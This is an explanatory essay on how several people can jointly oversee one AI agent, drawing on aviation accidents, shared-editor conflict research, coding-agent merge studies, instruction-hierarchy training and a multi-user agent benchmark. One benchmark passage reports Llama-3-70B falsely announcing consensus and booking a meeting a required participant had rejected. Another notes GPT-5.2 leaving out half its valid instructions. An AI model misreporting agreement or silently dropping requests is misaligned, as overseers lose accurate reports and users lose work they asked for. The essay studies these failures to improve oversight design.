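A read receipt proves only that a message was on a screen, so it is appropriate when a colleague's plans depend on a simple fact and a mistake would do little harm. If Chloe moves her deadline from noon to one o'clock and Ana's receipt is still missing at 11:30, Chloe knows to ring her.

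An acknowledgement is necessary when a colleague must do or avoid doing something and a misunderstanding could cause irreversible damage. Ben's ban on deletions is one case. Handing over supervision is another, because the agent may go unsupervised if an overseer leaves before a colleague has accepted the job.

### Ben's stop, with evidence

The stop must take effect at 10:10 without waiting for anyone to read or acknowledge it. A colleague who reconstructs the morning next week needs only the log entry. But Ana needs to acknowledge that the agent has to stay stopped, because she can undo the stop with one click.

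Suppose Ben adds a reason at 10:11: "Nobody has checked the backup." Receipts show that Chloe has read it and Ana has not, so he can ring Ana. If he doesn't notice, the reason can still appear when Ana presses the resume button at 10:20, and the agent can stay paused until she replies. A button labelled "I understand" would be weak evidence that she does, because clicking it can become a habit, just as approving an agent's requests can. A reply in her own words is better. For example, "OK, I'll restart it after lunch" would show Ben that she has taken his condition for a delay. If she writes "I'll leave it off until you've checked the backup", he can see that she expects him to check it, and do so. Her reply should go in the shared thread so that Chloe, who could also resume the agent, can see it.

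Ana doesn't need to know that Ben has read her reply. If the reply goes missing, she still waits, and at worst Ben rings her unnecessarily. The generals had no such option, since each needed the other's cooperation to attack. One acknowledgement is enough here because a missing message leaves the agent stopped and the tables intact.

### Two commands in one cockpit

People can also know about both commands and still choose the wrong one. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the final minute.

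Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Each carried TCAS, a warning system that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. In Zurich, a single controller was handling these two aircraft from one workstation and a third aircraft from another.

- **21:34:49.** The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. They begin to do so.
- **21:34:56.** TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilot obeys.
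- **21:34:59.** The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb. The pilot in command answers, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.
- **21:35:03.** The controller, unaware of the TCAS commands, repeats the instruction to descend.
- **21:35:19.** The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear it, partly because of a call at the other workstation.
- **21:35:24.** TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot again points this out.
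- **21:35:32.** The aircraft collide, both still descending.

According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Simulations by the European agency Eurocontrol showed that the TCAS commands would also have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

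The Tupolev's crew had received both commands, so showing them either one again would not have settled which to obey. The rules were unclear, because their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise. If the crew had obeyed such a rule, it would probably have prevented the collision, even with the controller still unaware. A rule to follow the controller over TCAS would not have worked, because the controller had given the Boeing no instruction to descend or climb. Its pilot would still have followed the TCAS command to descend while the Tupolev descended on the controller's instruction.

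No automatic link sent TCAS commands to the controller, and in 2004 the BFU recommended developing one. At 21:35:03 he repeated his instruction to descend, which strengthened the crew's belief that they were right to do so. With a link, he might not have repeated it, but he would have had only seven seconds to notice and react. The BFU also doubts that he could have found a safe new instruction once both aircraft were descending.

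Knowing about the aircraft themselves earlier would have helped the controller much more. A visual alert, unavailable that night because of maintenance, would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough for him to separate the aircraft before TCAS issued any command. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him, but could not get through.

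Arbitration is the rule or process that settles which of several competing inputs the agent follows. As in the pilots' case, it would solve only part of Ana and Ben's problem. A rule that the agent deletes nothing while Ben's ban stands would protect the tables even if Ana never read the ban. But with that rule alone, Chloe would not learn that her noon deadline was in danger, and Ana would not get a chance to arrange the backup check before Ben felt he had to stop the agent. Unlike the pilots, who had to choose within seconds, Ana can leave the agent idle while she rings Ben.

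## Conflict in shared editing, and what carries over to instructions

Since the 1980s, people who build shared editors have had to deal with users undoing each other's work. *Concurrency Control in Groupware Systems* (Ellis and Gibbs, 1989) gives the example of one person deleting a sentence while another inserts a word into it. Ellis and Gibbs had built GROVE, an outline editor for several people at once, and needed a rule for what each screen should then show. Instructions to a shared agent are also text that several people write at once, so it seems natural to borrow methods from shared editors.

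### Locking and optimistic editing

The simplest method is a lock, which stops anyone else from changing a passage until the person editing it releases it. Ellis and Gibbs had several objections. Getting a lock takes time, and anyone else who wants to edit the passage has to wait. When someone types one letter, it isn't clear whether to lock the word, the sentence or the paragraph. If the lock ends when the cursor moves away, a person who leaves a line to copy a phrase may return to find that a colleague has locked it. A lock on a whole session lets only one participant edit at a time, much like exclusive control of an agent.

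Optimistic editing lets everyone change anything immediately and repairs any conflict afterwards. Greenberg and Marwood (1994), in *Real Time Groupware as a Distributed System*, considered how this looks to users. Someone may start dragging a box while the software is still requesting a lock on it, and if the request fails, the box jumps back. That is a nuisance in a drawing program, but if an agent deletes a table on Ana's instruction before Ben's objection arrives, it may be impossible to restore the table.

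Databases use locks too, but Ellis and Gibbs saw a basic difference in purpose. A database is meant to give each user the illusion of being its only user, while groupware is meant to make each user's actions visible to the others. An agent that resumes work for Ana at 10:20 without mentioning Ben gives her the same illusion when she needs to be aware of his actions.

### How an editor merges two changes

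Operational transformation, the method that Ellis and Gibbs proposed, needs no locks. It adjusts each incoming change to account for changes its author had not yet seen. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a copy of the text "abc", in which "a" is at position 0. At the same moment, Ana inserts "x" at position 0 and Ben deletes the "c" at position 2. Each copy then receives the other person's change.

| Step | Ana's copy | Ben's copy |
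|---|---|---|
| Start | abc | abc |
| Own change | Insert "x" at 0: xabc | Delete position 2: ab |
| Colleague's change, unadjusted | Delete position 2: xac | Insert "x" at 0: xab |
| Colleague's change, adjusted | Delete position 3: xab | Insert "x" at 0: xab |

Ana's "x" has pushed every letter on her copy one place to the right, so Ben's deletion must move to position 3. Without the adjustment, her copy would lose the "b". Ana's insertion needs no adjustment on Ben's copy, because it comes before the letter he deleted. In general, when a deletion at position p is adjusted for an insertion at position q, it stays at p if p < q and moves to p + 1 otherwise.

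The adjusted changes must satisfy D′ ∘ I = I′ ∘ D, where I is the insertion, D is the deletion, a prime marks the adjusted version, and the change to the right of ∘ happens first. Both sides give "xab". Ellis and Gibbs call this condition necessary but not sufficient. For example, a rule that turned every incoming change into "erase everything" would also satisfy it, because both copies would end up empty.

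In 1998 Chengzheng Sun and colleagues added a requirement, intention preservation, that rules this out. They defined the intention of a change as its effect on the copy where its author made it. An editor preserves the intention if the change has the same effect on every copy and doesn't disturb changes that others made independently. Ben's intention was to remove the "c", so removing the "b" would violate it.

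The software also has to account for what each person had seen when they made a change. If the "x" had already reached Ben's screen when he deleted position 2, he meant the "b", and moving his deletion would be wrong. Ellis and Gibbs's system therefore sends each change with a state vector, a list of how many changes from each participant the sender's copy had already applied. The receiving copy uses the vector to determine whether to adjust the change.

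Google Docs adopted operational transformation, though researchers found errors in the original algorithm some years after 1989. A later family of methods, conflict-free replicated data types, avoids shifting positions. A text editor of this kind gives every letter a permanent identifier, so Ben's computer sends an instruction to delete the letter with a particular identifier, wherever that letter now is. The designers choose the operations so that copies agree once they have received the same changes, even if in a different order.

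Merging rules rely on guesses about what people want. When two people delete the same letter at once, Ellis and Gibbs's rule discards one deletion, since carrying out both would remove an extra letter. When two people insert the same letter in the same place, the rule also keeps only one, which is probably right if both were correcting the same typo. But suppose Ana and Chloe each tell the agent to credit a customer €10. Chloe may have missed Ana's message, or the customer may have complained about two different things. The messages look the same either way, so only Ana and Chloe can say whether the customer should get €10 or €20.

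### Textual, semantic and goal conflicts

Suppose Ana types "delete the old tables" into a shared document while Ben types "delete nothing". Either method will deliver both lines, complete and in the same order, to every copy. It will also preserve both intentions in Sun's sense, because each person's edit added a line and both lines are there. But an agent that reads the document still cannot follow both instructions.

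The word "conflict" covers three different situations here.

| Kind of conflict | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Two changes affect the same part of a text, and the software cannot combine them | Ana sets a script to copy 500 rows at a time, while Ben changes the same line to 50 |
| Semantic | The software can combine the changes, but the result fails or does something neither person intended | Chloe renames a column, while Ana adds a report that uses the old name |
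| Goal | People want outcomes that cannot all come about | Chloe wants the old tables gone by noon, while Ben wants them kept until a check that will end at 3 p.m. |

Software can find a textual conflict by comparing lines. It can find some semantic conflicts by running the combined program. To find a goal conflict, someone has to know what the people want, which may not be in the text. One kind of conflict also doesn't imply another. If Ana and Ben are both happy with 200 rows at a time, they have a textual conflict but no goal conflict, and they can settle it in a minute.

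### Conflicts that a clean merge hides

Programmers have good records of editing conflicts because each developer usually works on a private copy of the program and later merges it with everyone else's. Version control software, most often Git, stores the successive versions. If Git cannot combine two changes, it stops and puts conflict markers around the disputed lines, and a person has to choose what to keep.

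In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (2011), Brun, Holmes and colleagues examined nine open-source projects and found that 564 of 3,562 merges (16%) had a textual conflict. For three of the projects, they could also build the merged program and run its tests. In those three, 1,428 merges combined cleanly as text, but 133 of them (9%) failed to build or failed a test. These failures made up a third of all the conflicts in the three projects. About a third of the clean merges failed in the Perl project, compared with about 5% in the Git project.

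The true number of semantic conflicts is probably higher, since a test finds only what someone thought to test for. These figures also don't include goal conflicts, because a program that deletes the old tables at noon, as Chloe wanted, would pass its tests.

Conflicts can also last a long time before anyone deals with them. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) reports that textual conflicts lasted 3.2 days on average, with a median of 0.7 days. The average was revised down from 9.8 days in the earlier paper. In one project, a conflict lasted 334 days.

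To shorten that time, the same researchers built a tool called Crystal. It works in the background on a separate copy of the code, where it merges the work that developers have committed (saved as a finished step), builds the result and runs the tests. By default it checks for new work every ten minutes. Crystal reports a conflict only when the merge, build or tests fail, whereas a simpler tool might warn a developer whenever a colleague edits code that theirs depends on, even if the edit doesn't affect them. In the histories of the nine projects, 19% of the merges that developers could have made earlier would have produced a textual conflict, so Crystal would often have had a conflict to report. These histories can't show whether the developers would have acted on the reports.

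### Do people act on a warning?

Sarma, van der Hoek and Redmiles (2007) tested this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Workspace Awareness in Software Configuration Management Systems* with Palantír, a tool that marks files in a programmer's file list. A blue triangle means that a colleague is changing the same file. A red triangle means that there is an indirect conflict, the researchers' term for a change in one file that affects ongoing work in another. Most semantic conflicts are indirect.

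Students worked one at a time on a small Java program, each believing they were in a team of three. The researchers played the two teammates, answered questions by instant message, and introduced conflicts at set points. In the first experiment, three students had Palantír and three had only ordinary version control. Each student faced four direct and four indirect conflicts. The Palantír group found and resolved 10 of its 12 indirect conflicts. The other group found and resolved 3 of 12, and noticed those three only because the same file also had a direct conflict.

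The second experiment is more informative about Ana, Ben and Chloe. All eight students used Palantír and could see which files their teammates were changing. Four of them also got the red triangles. The other four had diagrams of how the parts of the program depended on each other, which gave them enough information to work out the indirect conflicts themselves. They found 3 of their 8 conflicts, while the group with explicit warnings found all 8. One of the four without warnings found both of hers by checking for updates before and after every task. She said she was "traumatized" by earlier mishaps.

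Like the students with the diagrams, Chloe has to work out for herself that Ben's backup check threatens her deadline, and these results suggest that she may well miss it. The exact proportions don't mean much, because the groups were tiny, the program had only about 500 lines, and the teammates always answered at once. Later laboratory experiments also found that Palantír led people to detect and resolve more conflicts, and to do so earlier.

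Students who noticed a warning about their current work usually messaged the teammate, postponed the task or wrote a temporary placeholder. But they largely ignored warnings about tasks they had already finished, because in version control the person who submits second normally has to fix the conflict. One student missed an indirect conflict because another icon covered the red triangle.

So the timing of an agent's warning matters as much as its content. Ana finished her part when she gave her instruction at 10:00. A warning at 10:05 might seem to her like Ben's problem, since he wrote second. At 10:20 she is about to press resume, so a warning then concerns something she is doing.

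### When colleagues use separate coding agents

Coding agents now produce many of the changes that developers have to merge, usually as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can accept or reject. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 pull requests from five coding agents into their target projects and found textual conflicts in 27.67%. The sample left out requests that projects had already accepted, so the rate for all agent requests may be quite different. About 10% of requests that changed around two lines had a conflict, compared with nearly 30% of those that changed around 25.

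A pull request can also conflict with another that is still open. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of agent pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same project. They tried to merge one pair of simultaneous requests from each of several hundred projects. The requests conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from two different products. The 19.8% is close to the 19% that Brun and colleagues found for human developers, but the projects and methods differ too much to conclude that agents and people conflict equally often.

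The doubling for pairs from different products may reflect differences between projects rather than better coordination between agents of the same make. Only 122 of the 2,807 projects had overlapping requests from different products, and those could be unusually busy. The data also don't show who was behind each request, so two requests from the same product may come from one person or from two colleagues who have never spoken.

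Many of these conflicts were about more than wording. In 27% of the conflict reports, one request changed a file that the other removed, and in 15% both created the same file with different contents. Xu and colleagues point out that Git can detect clashing lines but not clashing intent. But a clash over whether a file should exist strongly suggests that two people, or their agents, have different plans.

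Colleagues who share one agent lose the hint of disagreement that a merge conflict gives. Suppose Ana and Ben use separate coding agents, and Ana's agent removes a script that Ben's has just improved. Git stops the merge, someone has to look at it, and Ana and Ben may discover that they disagree. If they share an agent that works on a single copy of the files, the agent reads both messages and writes one version of the script. No textual conflict occurs, even when Ana and Ben still want different things, and the project's history shows only one change.

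### Undoing a colleague's work

Visible conflicts cause problems too, because people mind having their work undone. Any Wikipedia editor can revert a page to an earlier version, which cancels someone's edit. In *He Says, She Says*, Kittur and colleagues (2007) used these reverts to map disputes. Their software drew editors who reverted each other far apart, and on contested articles the editors separated into camps. The pattern of reverts revealed a conflict over goals that no single edit would have shown.

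Reverts strongly discourage the editors whose work they undo. Across 400,000 Wikipedia revisions, however, they led to more good work than was lost by driving editors away. They were especially damaging when a much more experienced editor reverted a newcomer. Under Wikipedia's "bold, revert, discuss" custom, one editor makes a change, another reverts it, and the two then talk. Ben's unexplained stop at 10:10 is like a revert without the discussion.

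Co-writers take more care when they know each other. *Tracking Changes in Collaborative Writing* (Birnholtz and Ibara, 2012) found that people consider how a visible edit will affect their relationship with the colleague whose text they change. *Territorial Functioning in Collaborative Writing* (Larsen-Ledet and Korsgaard, 2019) describes co-writers who treat parts of a shared document as somebody's territory. Similarly, some of the teams described earlier regarded an agent as belonging to its creator.

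Attribution may therefore make overseers hesitate. If Ben's name will appear when he cancels Ana's instruction, he may politely ask her about it first, and the agent may delete a table while he waits for her answer. Hiding his name could make him less hesitant, but Ana wouldn't know whom to ask about the cancellation. It seems better to show the name and make it normal to stop an agent first and discuss it afterwards, much as Wikipedia editors revert a change and then discuss it.

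### Which remedies work for instructions

Of the methods used in shared editing, early warning carries over best to instructions. When Ben writes at 10:05, software could compare his message with the instructions already in force and tell both him and Ana about any conflict. The Palantír results suggest that the warning should describe the conflict instead of just announcing a new message. Ana would have less to work out from "Deleting the old tables would break Ben's instruction to keep them until someone checks the backup" than from "Ben posted in this thread".

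Something like Crystal is also possible. The agent could rehearse its plan on a copy of the database, and the harness could list the tables that would be missing at the end. This would reliably catch a planned deletion without anyone having to interpret the messages. It would not show that Chloe's deadline is at risk unless someone had entered how long the backup check takes. A language model comparing the messages might notice the deadline problem, but it could also raise false alarms, and people who see many false alarms start ignoring all of them.

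The state vector is useful too. When Ana presses resume, her computer could send the number of the last message it displayed to her. The harness could then detect that Ben's ban and his stop came later, and show her both before it restarts the agent, without having to understand either message. Like a read receipt, though, the number would not prove that Ana had taken in what was displayed.

Attribution carries over to instructions with little change, provided people don't have to look for the name. In the version of Palantír that the students used, marks in the file list showed how much of a file had changed but not who was changing it. The students found it cumbersome to look up the name elsewhere, and Sarma and colleagues decided to add it to the list. This is another reason to put Ben's name beside the resume button.

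An agent can make reversible changes only where its tools allow it. A revert on Wikipedia does little lasting damage because the page history keeps both versions. The agent could imitate this by renaming the old tables and deleting them a week later, which would give Ana most of what she wants while leaving Ben time for his check. It cannot take back an email sent to 4,000 customers. Smaller steps might also help, as they seem to with pull requests. If the agent deletes one table and then pauses, a colleague who objects has lost one table instead of six.

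Automatic merging doesn't carry over to instructions. An editor can move Ben's deletion from position 2 to position 3 because it tracks where every letter went, and it doesn't have to determine which letters the text should contain. Combining instructions does require a judgment about what should be done, unless there is a way to satisfy everyone. If the backup check runs past noon, any single plan favours either Ben or Chloe, so software that produces one makes a decision that was theirs to make.

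When two people make incompatible changes to an object, some shared editors keep both versions and let them pick one later. An agent could do this with two drafts of a report, but not with the company's database, because at one minute past noon the old tables either exist or don't. The language model will still respond to Ben's and Chloe's messages in some way, and unlike Git, it may not stop to mark the conflict.

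## How language models choose between conflicting instructions

At 10:05 the model's prompt contains both Ana's request to delete the old tables and Ben's request to keep them. Unless the harness has its own rule for resolving such conflicts, the model chooses between the requests when it generates its next tool call. Its choice depends largely on how its developers trained it to handle conflicting requests.

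### One user role for everyone

Most chat formats, like the one in Codex, have a single user role for whatever people type and an assistant role for the model's messages. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this setup with two ways of including more people.

| Format | Roles | How Ana's and Ben's messages reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-user | System, user, assistant | As if one person had written both |
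| Multi-user, serialised | System, user, assistant | As one user's text, with a name attached to each message |
| Multi-user, native | System, Ana, Ben, assistant | Each under its sender's own role |

None of the interfaces Yang and colleagues tested offered separate roles for several users, so they used the serialised format, in which a name is just part of the text. If Ana pastes a line from Ben into her message, the model has to work out from the wording which of them is speaking. The researchers tried three ways of attaching names: a phrase such as "Ana says", a name with a colon, and tags around each person's text. The choice made little difference in their tests of access to confidential data, so neater labels alone probably won't help much.

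Training has a similar limitation. Developers first train a model on prompts that are each paired with one good response. They then usually collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a second model to predict those choices with a score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. The first model learns to produce high-scoring responses. Even if Ana would rate a response nine out of ten and Ben would rate it two, r(x, y) is a single number. Yang and colleagues argue that this number represents an average user's preference and can't show that a response is good for one person and bad for another.

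### Ranking roles does not rank people

Developers have trained models to rank instructions by role since at least 2024. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so text from an untrusted website could carry as much weight as the developer's rules. It proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 method trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels. The 2026 paper extends the training to five levels.

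Each message has a level, and when two messages conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. But Ana and Ben both write as users, so their messages have the same level and the rule doesn't determine which one to follow. Adding levels doesn't solve this unless each person has a separate level.

Following the latest message within a level works for a single user, who has presumably changed their mind, but with three overseers it would let Ana's "carry on" at 10:20 replace a ban she has never read.

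The hierarchy can still help indirectly, but only if someone first writes a rule into the system message. If the company writes "only Ben may approve deletions" there, a model trained this way should apply that rule even when Ana, a user, asks for something else.

### The choice as an equation

Yang and colleagues describe the agent's problem as

max over a ∈ A of Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C^share, Π).

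Here A is the set of actions the agent could take, such as replies or tool calls, and a is one of them. The sum runs over the N users. Uᵢ is the value of the action to user i, including whether their task succeeds and whether their private information stays private. Cᵢ is that user's private context, pᵢ is their authority, and wᵢ ≥ 0 is the weight someone outside the model has given them. C^share is the context users share. Π is an explicit policy, and F is the set of actions it permits.

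The policy contains two kinds of rule. A precedence rule forbids satisfying a lower-ranking person's request at the expense of a higher-ranking person's conflicting request. An access rule forbids revealing private information to people the policy doesn't authorise.

Suppose the backup check ends at 3 p.m. and Chloe wants the old tables gone by noon. The sums below use made-up values for two possible actions.

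| Action | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum with equal weights of 1 | Sum if Ben's weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at noon, unchecked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete after the check | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

With equal weights, the agent deletes the tables before anyone has checked the backup. Ana only slightly prefers not to wait, but that is enough to decide the result. Doubling Ben's weight reverses it. A precedence rule that puts Ben first on deletions would remove the noon deletion from F, so the weights would no longer matter. The equation takes the weights and the rule as given, but choosing them is the difficult part.

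*Harness-MU* (2026) implements such a policy in software around the model. It assigns each user a fixed level in a strict order of authority, and the agent must follow the core goals of the highest-ranking active users. A single order for all decisions would suit Ana and Ben badly, because Ben should probably decide about deletions and Ana about the rest of the move, whichever of them is more senior.

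### Testing models on conflicting requests

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, their benchmark for agents with several users. For each type of test, they set in advance the rules and how much weight each user gets. When users give conflicting instructions, the model should follow the user with more authority, however strongly the other feels. When the agent arranges a meeting, all users have equal weight, and the time must suit everyone who is required to attend. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model follows a stated policy, which is easier than finding a fair one.

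The instruction tests involve two to ten simulated employees, with authority levels from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. In one example, the chief executive wants to halt work on a new model while an engineer wants to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The prompt tells the model to satisfy all compatible requests and to favour higher authority when requests conflict. In 304 scenarios, the model has to list which instructions it accepts and which it refuses. The score is

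F1 = 2 × |accepted ∩ valid| / (|accepted| + |valid|),

where "valid" means the instructions it should accept.

Suppose Ana wants the tables copied and the old ones deleted at once, Ben, who has the most authority, wants nothing deleted before a check, and Chloe wants progress reports. All four instructions are valid except the immediate deletion. A model that accepts the copying, the deletion and the reports has accepted two of the three valid instructions, so its F1 score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. A model that accepts all four scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 3) = 0.86, even though it has accepted both the immediate deletion and the ban on it. A model that accepts only Ben's ban scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. F1 counts every mistake equally, so a high score doesn't show that a model avoids irreversible mistakes.

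Scores ranged from 14.8% for Llama-3-8B, a small older model, to 97.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9%. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1%, mainly because it left out more than half of the instructions it should have accepted. This can confuse overseers as much as obeying the wrong person would, since a harmless request goes undone and its author may not know why.

A larger set of 1,298 scenarios tests whether models carry out the right instructions, using requirements that software can check, such as the length of a report. Nearly every model did worse when the users' requests conflicted.

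| Model | Accuracy, compatible requests | Accuracy, conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |

The conflict itself may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues tested four other models on single requests from these scenarios, with no other user in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on requests from the compatible scenarios but 66.5% on those from the conflicting ones, so the latter must have been harder in themselves. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, the competing messages did seem to be the problem. Removing them raised its accuracy on conflict scenarios from 60.2% to 71.2%.

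Adding a register of each user's identity, role and rank, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised accuracy by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and lowered it by 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy did not change significantly for the other two models. A company that writes "only Ben may approve deletions" into its system message should therefore test whether its model follows that rule.

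Job titles can also interfere with how a model ranks instructions. In another variant, the person with the most junior title had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, apparently because it partly assumed that senior people take priority. If Ben were a junior analyst responsible for backups, a model with that tendency might give his ban too little weight.

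### When the agent has to ask

The meeting tests come closer to the conversation that Ana, Ben and Chloe need to have. In half of the 216 scenarios, everyone states their availability at the start, while in the other half the agent has to ask for some of it. GLM-5.3, the best model on this task, found a valid time in 85.2% of the scenarios where availability was given at the start and 75.0% of those where it had to ask.

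Keeping track of several people seems to be harder for language models than asking for missing information. When the researchers kept the calendars the same but let a single organiser answer for everyone, success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across all four models. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 63.0% to 94.4% in the scenarios with full information. A team could have one person gather everyone's wishes before instructing the agent, but it would then lose much of the benefit of sharing an agent.

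Some models also report agreement when there is none. In one conversation, Llama-3-70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30. A required participant replied that he could only meet at 11:00 or 14:00. The model then told the group there was a consensus, told him the time worked for him too, and finalised the meeting for 10:30.

The absolute success rates depend on which language model simulates the users. The tests used DeepSeek-V3, and replacing it with GPT-4o-mini lowered success by 3 to 28 points. Human raters found most of a sample of 60 meeting and access scenarios plausible, but no real colleagues took part. Newer models have also appeared since the tests.

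The benchmark's main limitation for mutual awareness is how little users see. Each person writes to the agent in a private session and receives only the outcome of their own requests and any authorised changes to the shared context. In the instruction tests, all requests arrive together and the model answers once, so nobody can react. An agent could get full marks by refusing Ana's deletion even if Ana never learned that Ben had objected, because no score measures whether users find out about each other's instructions. The benchmark tests only how the agent arbitrates between instructions, and doing that well would not have prevented Ana's mistake at 10:20.

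### When it pays to misstate a preference

So far, everyone has told the agent what they really want. But if the agent combines people's wishes, someone may get a better result by exaggerating theirs. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a model in which a robot acts for several people and has to learn their preferences from their behaviour.

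In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about rules that turn people's inputs into one decision without using chance. If more than two outcomes are possible and no single person dictates the result, the rule will sometimes reward someone for misstating what they want. An agent that uses such a rule to choose between its overseers' conflicting instructions has the same weakness, however good its language model is.

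Suppose the agent keeps the old tables for the average number of days that people request. Ana requests one day, Chloe requests two, and Ben wants ten. If Ben requests ten, the agent keeps the tables for 13/3, or about 4.3, days. If he requests 27, the average is (1 + 2 + 27)/3 = 10, which is what he wanted. With N people, a person's best request is N times their own target minus the total of everyone else's requests. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that the same calculation works against a common method for teaching robots from demonstrations, and that a computer can do it quickly.

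Ben needs to know the others' requests to arrive at 27, so making instructions visible can make exaggeration easier. If the agent tends to favour requests marked "urgent", a shared thread would also let everyone discover this, and they might soon mark every request "urgent".

Visibility can also discourage overseers from exaggerating, which matters because, as the same paper shows, a person can gain by misstating their preference. Suppose three people vote on what to do with the tables, and the agent breaks ties at random. Ben values deleting after the check at 0.5, keeping the tables for a week at 0.4, and deleting at noon at 0.1. Ana votes for noon and Chloe for a week. If Ben votes honestly, the three options tie, and he gets (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = 0.33 on average. If he votes for a week instead, that option wins and he gets 0.4.

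Now suppose the choice Ben votes for also affects him directly, and that this matters to him as much as what the agent does. An honest vote gives him 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the false one gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so he does better by voting honestly. β is the importance of these direct effects relative to the agent's action, so it is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. This change reduces the share of possible preferences that a voter could gain from misstating in a vote of this kind from one third to one ninth. If β is large enough, voting honestly is always best.

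A typed instruction has almost no direct consequences, so β is close to zero for overseers by default. A team could raise β by making whoever demands a backup check carry it out. Putting names on instructions may have a similar effect, because Ana can ask Ben why he needs 27 days when the check takes an afternoon. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues make a comparable point about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that in 2016 took pranksters less than a day to teach to post racist remarks. They think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

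Whether visible instructions encourage or discourage exaggeration depends partly on when people see them. If the agent needs preferences on a contested question, it could collect the answers privately and then publish them all at once with names. People could not adjust their answers to the others', but they would still have to defend them. Bans and warnings should appear immediately, because a delay could do more harm than any exaggeration. The people in the theorem care only about their own payoff, but colleagues such as Ben have less reason to exaggerate because they gain nothing if the whole move fails.

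### What the developers' rules say

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should treat competing instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with the model, and users. Claude should trust them roughly in that order, though Anthropic says this is "not a strict hierarchy" and that operators can't override some of users' entitlements. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a chain of command for prioritising and reconciling instructions. OpenAI gives the order as platform (OpenAI itself), developer and user.

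Both orders rank roles, so neither ranks Ana, Ben and Chloe against each other, since all three are users. Under Anthropic's rules, an operator can expand or restrict what users may change, up to the operator's own level of trust. The company running the migration could use this to give Ben authority over deletions. A developer message could set a similar rule under OpenAI's order, because developers rank above users. In both cases, whoever sets up the agent has to decide which users outrank others.

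The overseers may be unable to read the rule that tells the agent whose instructions to follow. Anthropic tells Claude to assume, unless the context suggests otherwise, that users can't see the operator's instructions. If the system message gives Ben control over deletions and Ana has never seen it, the agent's refusal will puzzle her as much as Ben's stop. A team that writes an authority rule for its agent should also make it readable to every overseer.

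How a message reaches the model also matters. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside search results, documents and other tool output as information rather than commands. If Ben types his ban to the agent directly, it is a user's instruction, but if the agent finds the same sentence while searching a Slack channel, it should take the ban into account and does not have to obey it. Ben may not notice the difference, because he typed the same words in Slack either way.

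### Decide silently, tell everyone, or ask first

An agent given conflicting instructions can choose between them without comment, choose and announce the choice, or ask the people involved and wait for an answer. According to Anthropic's constitution, Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but excessive caution also has drawbacks. An agent that asked about every small difference would be slow, and people would soon answer its questions without reading them.

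A silent decision is acceptable when nobody would act differently if they knew about it. If Ana wants the progress report as a list and Chloe wants a table, the agent can send a table with a list below it. Silence is much riskier at 10:05. If the agent obeys Ben and keeps copying without telling anyone, the tables are safe for now, but Ana still believes the agent will delete them, and Ben can't tell whether it has accepted his ban. That uncertainty might even be why he stops the agent five minutes later.

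The agent could easily fix this by posting an announcement: "Ben has asked me to delete nothing until someone checks the backup. I'm still copying, and I'll hold Ana's deletions until then." Ana would learn that Ben had imposed the ban and that it put her request on hold. If she disagreed, she could say so while the tables still existed. Announcing a decision to delete would not be enough, because the tables might be gone by the time Ben read the message. Like the participant who could not make 10:30, he would be learning of the decision too late to change it.

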